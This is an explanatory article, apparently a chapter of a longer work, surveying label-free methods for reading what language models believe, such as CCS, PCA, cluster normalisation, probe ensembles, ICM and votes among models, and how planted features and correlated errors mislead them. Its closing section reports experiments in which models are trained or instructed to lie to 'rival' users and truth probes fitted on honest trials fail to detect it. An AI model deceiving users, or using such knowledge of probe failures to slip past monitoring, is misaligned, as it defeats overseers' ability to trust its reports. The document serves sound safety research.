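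The theorems show only that these probes exist. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to produce most of them, and the theorems don't determine which of the remaining ones a search will find. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that this depends on the prompt, the model and the search procedure. CCS could still usually find truth, but something other than its loss would have to explain why.

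According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger had already constructed several different probes that each had a low CCS loss and high accuracy. He ran CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions that earlier probes had used, and average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. All of these probes do well on ordinary questions, so such questions can't show which of them, if any, matches what the model believes. The probes could easily give different answers about the medieval letters.

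### Experiments with more conspicuous features

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and two versions of the smaller T5, one with extra training in following instructions. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means, which divides the differences between pair halves into two clusters. They fitted each method from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. The results below are for Chinchilla unless another model is named.

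In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended with the judgement "positive" or "negative". The researchers appended a meaningless word, either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, using the same word in both halves of a pair. All three label-free methods identified the tone of the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent with it. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with its random start, and in a substantial number of runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

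If a PCA probe and a CCS probe both sort reviews by the last word, they will agree on nearly every review but classify only about half of them correctly. Keeping the run with the lowest loss does not prevent this, because by the first theorem a probe for "Banana" can have as low a loss as a probe for tone.

The result did not hold in every case. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the extra word. The extra word had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5, though some CCS runs on that model still found the word instead of the topic.

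The second experiment resembles the example of the invented archivist. Its prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly assigned opinion. CCS, PCA and k-means all tracked her opinion, and this time CCS did so consistently across random starts. The instruction-tuned T5 showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

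A prompt which says that everyone copies Alice also makes her opinion a good guide to the next word, so the methods may have found the answer that the model predicted would come next. Farquhar and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a probe may instead only detect whether two words match, without representing anyone's opinion. Each half of a pair contains Alice's verdict and a final verdict. If Alice says "positive", the two verdicts match in the "positive" half and differ in the "negative" half, and if she says "negative", the reverse is true. A probe that only detects matching words would therefore produce exactly the results that the researchers observed.

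In the third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The prompt explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It also gave examples in which she named the topic of a text, correctly except when the topic was a company. The final text came without her answer and was about a company half the time. Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the real topic.

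Comparing the two methods would have helped here. If a CCS probe tracked Alice's opinion and a PCA probe tracked the topic, they would disagree about nearly every company. A researcher without labels would notice that something was wrong, but she would not know which probe to discard. On the original T5, CCS seems mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company.

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three wordings that a researcher might reasonably choose, without planting a feature. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The first wording only asked whether an answer was true. The second added an instruction to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed that instruction to a Professor Smith. The longer wordings raised accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means. The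 differences were less systematic on the other models.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated this comparison with another set of true and false claims and a model called Mistral-7B:

| Method | Plain wording | Literal instruction | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
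| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with every wording, so information about the answers was always available to a linear probe. The wording changed how easily a label-free method could find that information. CCS and PCA also improved together, so a researcher who used only the plain wording could have seen them reach equal accuracy and had no hint that both were missing information the supervised probe could find.

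### Measuring the agreement

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. For each combination of model and dataset, they calculated how often the two methods would agree if their errors were independent, given their observed accuracies. They compared this with the actual rate of agreement, averaged over ten CCS runs. The actual rate was higher in every case.

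The two methods therefore shared more errors than chance would explain, but this could be because some questions are harder than others, not because both methods tracked the same wrong feature. Suppose two methods answer every question correctly in the easy half of a test and guess independently in the hard half. Each is 75 per cent accurate, so the formula for independent errors predicts 62.5 per cent agreement. They would actually agree on 75 per cent, without tracking any wrong feature in common. The heatmap of agreement rates therefore can't show whether the methods agreed because both tracked Alice's opinion or because some questions were harder. The experiments with planted features rule out difficulty as the explanation, because the difficulty of a review wouldn't make two methods sort it by the word "Banana".

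Farquhar and colleagues took the high agreement to suggest that the consistency requirement in CCS has little effect on its results. They also thought it made their findings more likely to apply to future methods, because two methods with very different motivations had behaved alike. The second inference is weaker than it looks, because CCS and PCA differ much less in their calculations than in their motivations.

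### Why CCS and PCA find similar directions

Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, attributed most of CCS's success to its use of contrast pairs. Other researchers usually credited the loss function and hardly mentioned the pairs. Each question is written out twice, and subtracting one version from the other cancels most of what the two have in common, so truth may be the main thing left. PCA reached 97 per cent of CCS's accuracy, and a related method that looks for two clusters in the differences reached 98 per cent. Those percentages come from a version of the results in which the simpler methods score slightly lower than in the published table above. Emmons suggested that even the remaining gap might come from the adjustable constant in a CCS probe, which PCA lacks.

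PCA also contains a version of the CCS requirements. Pick a direction in activation space, and let X be how far the "yes" half of a pair lies along it and Y how far the "no" half does. PCA chooses the direction in which X − Y varies most. Normalisation has already set the averages of X and Y to zero, so the variance is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E is the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair at 3 and −3 contributes 36, a pair at 3 and 3 contributes nothing, and a pair at 0.5 and −0.5 contributes 1.

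Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose. EleutherAI, which worked with her on a follow-up to CCS, later published the same argument in terms of correlation. A consistent person who strongly asserts something is unlikely to assert its negation, so high confidence in one half of a pair should go with low confidence in the other. PCA finds directions with this negative correlation and high variance. The algebra shows that PCA uses at least some of the consistency structure, which Farquhar and colleagues had described it as ignoring entirely.

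Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reached a similar conclusion by testing the two CCS losses separately. They fitted probes to the activations of Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time, on five datasets where full CCS did well. Average accuracies ranged from 87 to 100 per cent with both losses and from 81 to 100 per cent with the confidence loss alone, but were between 60 and 70 per cent with the consistency loss alone. The confidence loss is usually said to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but preventing that by other means did not restore the accuracy.

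On their analysis, the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. A probe can satisfy the consistency loss by picking a direction with little variation, because every score is then close to 0.5 and the scores for the two halves of a pair add up to about 1. To get scores near 0 and 1, it needs a direction with large differences between texts, and PCA also picks out directions like this. So the consistency loss, which enforces the logic of negation, contributes little on its own, and the confidence loss, which matters more, makes CCS behave like PCA. Fry, Fallows and colleagues, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, also found that a different loss, with one particular setting, gives a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS.

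Agreement between CCS and PCA is rather weak evidence that they work, because both start from the same normalised contrast pairs and both favour large, opposite differences. The agreement does help rule out some accidents of fitting, such as a CCS run that converged on a poor solution, because PCA has no random start.

### How a shared word survives subtraction

"Banana" can mislead either method even though both halves of a pair end in the same extra word, so subtracting one from the other should remove it. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, so its representation of "positive" followed by "Banana" would differ from that of "positive" followed by "Shed".

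Suppose that, along one direction, the activations take these invented values:

| Last word | "Positive" half | "Negative" half | "Positive" half, normalised | "Negative" half, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

If "Banana" and "Shed" each appear in half the prompts, the "positive" halves average 4 and the "negative" halves average −4. Normalisation subtracts these averages and leaves the values in the last two columns. The two halves of every pair now have opposite values, as CCS requires, and the sign depends only on which word ends the prompt. If this difference is larger than the difference between true and false statements, PCA will pick it too.

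Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy called cluster normalisation. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which should cancel truth because one half is true and the other false. Then they group the pairs with similar averages and normalise each group separately. In the example, the "Banana" pairs would form one group with averages of 5 and −5, and subtracting those leaves zero for every "Banana" pair. The same happens to the "Shed" pairs, which removes the distraction. Any method that works on contrast pairs can use the normalised activations.

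On Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy considerably in three of the four comparisons:

| Planted feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

A supervised probe scored 94 per cent with the random words and 85 per cent with Alice's opinion, so the repair is incomplete. The repair made no real difference in the experiment with the plain and literal wordings, which had no distracting feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't separate the model's own knowledge from the knowledge it represents a simulated character as having.

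The usual normalisation has another fault, which affects both CCS and PCA. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that subtracting the averages is safe only if about half the correct answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets that way, which requires labels. Suppose a true text has the value 1 along the truth direction, a false one has −1, and nine answers in ten are "yes". The "yes" halves then average 0.8 and the "no" halves average −0.8. After normalisation, a pair whose answer is "yes" has the values 0.2 and −0.2 instead of 1 and −1, so a little noise can reverse their order. If every answer is "yes", normalisation removes the difference between true and false texts.

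In tests on two of the datasets from 2022, CCS performed considerably worse once the split reached about 20 to 80 for film reviews and 10 to 90 for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It held up surprisingly well on some datasets. But if only a tenth of the disputed letters have a common author, the researcher's CCS and PCA probes would both use damaged activations, and noise that reversed a pair for one would often reverse it for the other.

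Together, the two findings reveal a problem for cluster normalisation. In the experiments Alice was right half the time, so the correct answers in each group formed by her opinion were evenly split between "yes" and "no". If an archivist were right 75 per cent of the time, the correct answer would be "yes" for three quarters of one group and "no" for three quarters of the other. Normalising each group separately would then remove some of the information about the truth along with the archivist's opinion, with a greater loss the more accurate the archivist is.

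### Later tests

The 2023 experiments used models that are now old, and attempts to repeat them have given weaker results. Laurito and colleagues found that most CCS runs on Mistral-7B did no better than chance on the reviews, but only a few followed Alice's stated opinion. On the other models, her opinion often interfered with the methods, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models, because CCS stayed accurate on all three with either kind of normalisation.

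In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95 per cent confident that CCS is unlikely to help alignment directly. They were 70 per cent confident that the same is true of the wider family of label-free methods based on consistency.

EleutherAI's follow-up did little to improve those odds. The group extended PCA with a requirement that paraphrases get similar scores and an optional use of labels. It tested the combinations on models that Belrose and her co-author Alex Mallen had earlier trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" appeared. It fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

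Averaged over all layers, PCA on contrast pairs scored 0.611 and a simple supervised probe scored 0.63. The best combinations, which rewarded variance and left out negation consistency, reached only 0.648. EleutherAI had expected variance to be useless because nothing about truth requires it. The group calls the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful and notes that the contrast pairs differed from the texts on which the models had learned their errors.

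Schouten and Bloem found that CCS and PCA can also disagree sharply. They read the activations at the answer word and at the full stop after it. At the answer word, the two methods had similar accuracy on most of the nine datasets. At the full stop, PCA fell close to chance on three datasets where CCS still did well. On statements about which country a city is in, for example, CCS was typically right 98 per cent of the time and PCA 51 per cent, so they can have agreed on only about half the statements. PCA's second direction, the one with the next most variation, was right 97 per cent of the time, which shows that the activations did contain information about truth but varied more along another feature.

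Schouten and Bloem also found a case in which nobody had planted the distraction. COPA, one of the datasets from 2022, asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. For instance, if a host serves dinner to his guests, the options might be that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. At the answer word, CCS typically scored 55 per cent and PCA 54 per cent. Schouten and Bloem then looked at the examples at either end of the strongest direction found by their own method, which is closely related to both. Unpleasant events were at one end and pleasant events at the other, so the direction seemed to track how pleasant the answer was.

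That reading comes from a small number of extreme examples, so it is less certain than the result with "Banana". But the second direction was right 70 per cent of the time, and PCA showed the same pattern, with 71 per cent for its second direction. Schouten and Bloem also found that CCS tended to be unreliable on datasets where no single direction stood out. A researcher can check for this without labels, and doing so would have made her suspicious of the COPA result. But she could not have used this check to detect the problem with a single dominant feature such as "Banana", and she would have needed the answers to learn that the second direction was better for COPA.

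## Larger groups of methods and majority voting

A researcher who distrusts the agreement between CCS and PCA could add more methods and take a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. If voters are each right more often than not and make independent mistakes, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If fifteen independent methods each judged about 70 per cent of the letters correctly, their majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

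Correlated errors limit this improvement, however many voters there are. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit for language models, but the mathematics applies to any voters. Suppose a hidden score determines whether each voter is right, and part of that score is common to everyone. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' scores. As the group grows, the individual parts average out and the common part remains. For voters with accuracy α, the majority's error rate approaches

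Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between scores | Error rate with unlimited voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 28% |
| 1 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters would only reduce the error rate from 30 to 23 per cent.

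### Stress tests of many methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared a wide range of methods on the same questions. They used versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that had not been trained to act as assistants. They used the version with 8 billion parameters for the experiments on distracting features and the version with 70 billion for some of the others.

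| Method | How it works | Labels used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the probabilities of the two answers to a bare question | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as worked examples, over several rounds | None |
| CCS and PCA | Fit a probe to contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Fits a supervised probe to statements that one number is larger than another | Easy questions only |
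| Hybrid | Fits one probe to the CCS loss on the hard questions and the supervised loss on the easy ones | Easy questions only |
| Ensembles | Add up the scores of many probes | None, or easy questions only |

Each ensemble contained 128 or 256 probes. These were either random directions in activation space or the first PCA components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most conspicuous feature was not truth, one of the others would be.

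### Weighting probes by consensus

A random probe is as likely to give true statements low scores as high ones, so adding up raw scores could make the probes cancel out. One solution, consensus weighting, decides which way round to use each probe by checking whether it agrees with the others:

1. Start the ensemble with one probe.
2. Use the next probe to label every training question, and count how often its labels match the ensemble's.
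3. If they match on more than half the questions, give the probe a weight of +1. Otherwise, give it −1, which reverses all its answers.
4. Add the probe's weighted scores to the ensemble's and repeat with the next probe.

Here is one round with invented scores for four letters, where a positive score means "yes":

| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble so far | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
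| New probe | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| New probe with weight −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Updated ensemble | 4 | −3 | 3 | −1 |

The new probe matches the ensemble only on the fourth letter, so the procedure reverses the probe. The ensemble's answers stay the same, but its scores for the first three letters move further from zero.

Consensus weighting can strengthen a shared error. Suppose every probe responds to both the archivist's opinion and the truth, but only 80 per cent as strongly to the truth, and the direction of each response is random. The opinion then determines every probe's answers, so consensus weighting flips probes until they all respond to the opinion in the same direction. About half will still respond to the truth in the wrong direction. In an ensemble of 256 such probes, the responses to the opinion add up to 256 units, while the responses to the truth mostly cancel, typically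 leaving about 0.8 × √256, or 13 units. The ensemble therefore responds to the truth only about 5 per cent as strongly as to the opinion, compared with 80 per cent for each probe.

PCA components behave differently because their scores are uncorrelated over the training questions. A new component will often agree with the ensemble on close to half of the questions, so small chance differences may determine its weight. The early components' scores also vary most, so they dominate the total. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling the probes to equal variance, but this reduced performance in the experiment where they tested it.

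The other weighting scheme uses each probe's AUROC on the easy questions. It subtracts 0.5, divides by 0.1 and gives the probe a weight proportional to the exponential of the result. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. This favours probes that identify the larger of two numbers well, whether or not they do well on the hard task.

### How the groups performed

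The first test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt gave one correct and one incorrect solution, and the methods had to identify the correct one. The researchers then added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached the same answer, much like Alice's opinion in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In the other versions, the solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

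Adding the professor's opinion reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three features to the model. That is plausible, but the main evidence for its salience is the drop in accuracy itself.

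The second test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Every statement had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better.

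A majority vote among these methods would have tended to reproduce the political labels and overrule the exception. Two methods that each match the political labels on 80 per cent of statements must agree with each other on at least 60 per cent. As with the letters, a small model may also contain little information about whether many of these statements are true.

Civil Comments is a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting had failed on LIAR, where a different method was the exception.

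In a test on sequences of computer commands, 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, and the task was to rank malicious sequences below safe ones. On the larger model, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method without the correct labels exceeded 0.75. On the smaller model, even the easy-to-hard probe reached only 0.67. The probe had an advantage because it never used the unbalanced training set. The best methods were the PCA ensembles in one test, bootstrapped prompting in another and the easy-to-hard probe in a third, but a researcher without labels would have had no reason to choose them.

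Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on a mixture of mathematics solutions and statements of political values, which have no factual answer. A good method would give the political statements intermediate scores. To check this, they calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics solutions. The share would be 50 per cent if a method scored both kinds of text identically. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 per cent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The mixture is artificial, and some methods partly separated the texts by source. Still, the result suggests that a group of methods could give confident scores to the disputed letters even if the model had no opinion about them.

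Cluster normalisation, which removed much of the distraction in Laurito and colleagues' tests, did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion. The ensembles and hybrids sometimes did better than the older methods but were not reliable either. These results may overstate how well the label-free probes work, because the researchers used labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

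Canavan and colleagues warn that such methods could fail silently. Their example is a method used to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Good results on standard mathematics questions would not show that the method can detect this, and the people relying on it might not learn that it fails until after a catastrophe.

### Labels that predict one another

Agreement can also be used to produce answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from the others. This should be easier when the labels all follow one idea, such as whether a calculation is correct.

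For each question xᵢ, with proposed label yᵢ, the method asks the model how probable that label is given all the other labelled examples. It then computes

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

where I counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is about −10.5. If it gives each a probability of 0.6, the sum is about −51. Giving every question the same label would make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalises contradictions such as marking two different answers to one calculation as correct.

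There are too many possible combinations to try them all. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a question, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

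The number T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept when T is 10, but less than a 1 per cent chance when T is 1. This lets the search escape from poor early choices, while keeping fewer changes that lower the score later on.

Wen and colleagues used the resulting labels to train Llama models and compared them with models trained on human-provided labels. These are the percentages of correct answers on new questions:

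| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

The reference labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks, but those for the last task came from individual human annotators, so they contained mistakes.

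Two checks make the results more convincing. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's, and the models did substantially worse with them than with ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. In a test on common misconceptions, starting the search with only wrong labels reduced performance only moderately, so success didn't depend on starting with correct ones.

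ICM also did well on a task that people find hard. Models read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was more likely to be the man's. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time, and a model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80 per cent of the time, almost the same as one trained on the correct labels. The researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender, but nobody has comparable information about the medieval scribes.

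Another test shows how a coherent set of labels can fail to match the intended criterion. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. This was expected, because nothing in the prompt revealed the preference for the sun. The labels may well have followed some other idea of a good poem, and high mutual predictability would not have revealed the mismatch.

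With factual questions, the model has at least learned the intended concept. But labels that follow a professor's opinion should also be easy to predict from one another, and the main benchmarks contained no competing labels of this kind. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM in their stress tests. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that this method produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. The failure of bootstrapped prompting on LIAR is therefore a reason to worry about ICM, though not a direct test of it.

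It is also unclear how much ICM improves on older methods. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a contributor reports that CCS performs about as well as a version of ICM that uses probes, and suggests that both mainly look for a wide gap between two groups of examples. The table shows a much larger difference between CCS and ICM, but it covers a version of ICM that uses the whole model, so both findings can be right.

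### Comparing different models

All these methods use a single model, so one reply is to compare several models from different developers. Other models' answers may be evidence about who wrote the letters, but they are at most indirect evidence of what the researcher's own model believes. And the comparison helps only if the models don't make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option:

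| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

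Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common might choose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance. That would help explain the result but would not make a vote more useful. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of correct labels to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

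Their measure can't be used for yes-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed one that can. For yes-no answers it reduces to

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement assumes independent errors at the models' known accuracies. For the invented probe and model that were each 70 per cent accurate and agreed on 90 per cent of the letters, k is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.76. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would produce.

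Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty seems unlikely to explain the trend. If the trend continues, a panel of advanced models will provide less independent evidence than a panel of weaker ones, even though each member is more accurate.

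For numerical answers, n answers whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could not raise this above 1.7.

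*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, all sensible forecasters will make similar errors on an outcome that nobody could have predicted.

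In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested votes among models directly. They collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them. None was consistently more accurate than single answers, but they could easily have missed gains of a few points because one dataset had only 35 questions and the others had 100 each. On one set of factual questions, a majority vote among a single model's answers appeared to raise its accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent, but the margin of error was about eight points.

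They also gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, with a correlation of up to 0.35 after adjusting for how often each model chose each letter. So shared knowledge can't be the only reason models agree. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reaches the same conclusion about voting and suggests a more modest use for agreement, as a warning sign that a question needs further checking.

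In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which the paper presents as evidence that the group had the answers. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

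The makeup of the panel also affects how well voting works. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. Errors shared within that family could outvote a correct answer from the best model, and voting beat that model by only 0.4 points overall.

Comparing a vote with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, since a researcher without labels wouldn't know which model was best. A vote could still beat a model picked at random. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models with overlapping training data can't be fully independent, but reports that the errors of mixed groups were uncorrelated enough for voting to work in practice. Its aim was to keep answers stable when the input changes. For the letters, a vote might stop the answer from changing with every rewording, but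 if all 15 models had learned the same scholarly mistake, they would repeat it however she worded the question.

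## Supervised probes that agree because their training labels cannot tell two properties apart

Correct labels would have kept a probe from learning "Banana", because that word matched the right answer only about half the time. But when two properties have identical labels on every example used to fit a probe, the fit can't show which one the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing.

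The researcher with the medieval letters might fit a second probe to a new set of ordinary facts and find that it agrees with her first probe on all of them. But if some other property coincides with truth in both sets of facts, either probe could still track that property instead of truth when she applies it to the letters.

### A game that separates truth from the expected answer

In Jayabahu's game, a model receives a secret bit in its opening instructions, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a single letter. Each prompt assigns two random letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, to keep the meaning of the answer separate from the symbol that expresses it.

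Jayabahu recorded four labels for every trial. With the flag set to 1 and that code, they are:

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the letter it should use comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The bit the model actually reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

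A researcher who wants a truth probe would naturally train it on trials where the model is supposed to be honest, which here are the ally trials. On every ally trial, the truth label equals the action label, which marks the prescribed answer. Logistic regression therefore receives the same activations and labels whether the researcher is fitting a "truth" probe or a "prescribed answer" probe, and it returns the same weights for both.

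On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. AUROC counts how often items labelled 1 outscore items labelled 0, so swapping the labels turns every win into a loss. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two rival trials whose bit is 0, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two whose bit is 1. Only one of the four possible comparisons (0.7 against 0.6) puts the 1 ahead, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer it is 0.75. In general, on rival trials,

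AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A score near 0 means that the probe tracks the prescribed answer almost perfectly, but it would also look like evidence that the model had hidden or erased the truth. Jayabahu confirmed the equation on 751 combinations of model and layer, but this only checked the code, because the equation follows from the labels alone.

### Results on rival trials

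Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's open model Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 ± 0.005 on new rival trials (standard deviation over three training runs). A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the true bit was still in the activations and could be decoded linearly.

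Other models and other ways of producing false answers gave these results:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
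| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows gave every rival the same bit, whatever the truth was, and so were wrong about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes mostly tracked the truth, even though the labels were aliased in the same way as in the other rows. Even within one model, the reward-trained Gemma, ally-fitted probes from earlier layers ranked rival trials correctly and those from the last layers ranked them in reverse. A probe fitted on aliased labels can therefore follow either property on new data, and nobody can tell which from the fitting data.

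The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had the advantage of seeing labelled rival trials, but it also had about 700 training examples instead of 350. Jayabahu did not compare probes fitted on equal amounts of data, so the experiment shows that the true bit is recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A researcher monitoring a model for deception may also have no labelled examples of deception to add.

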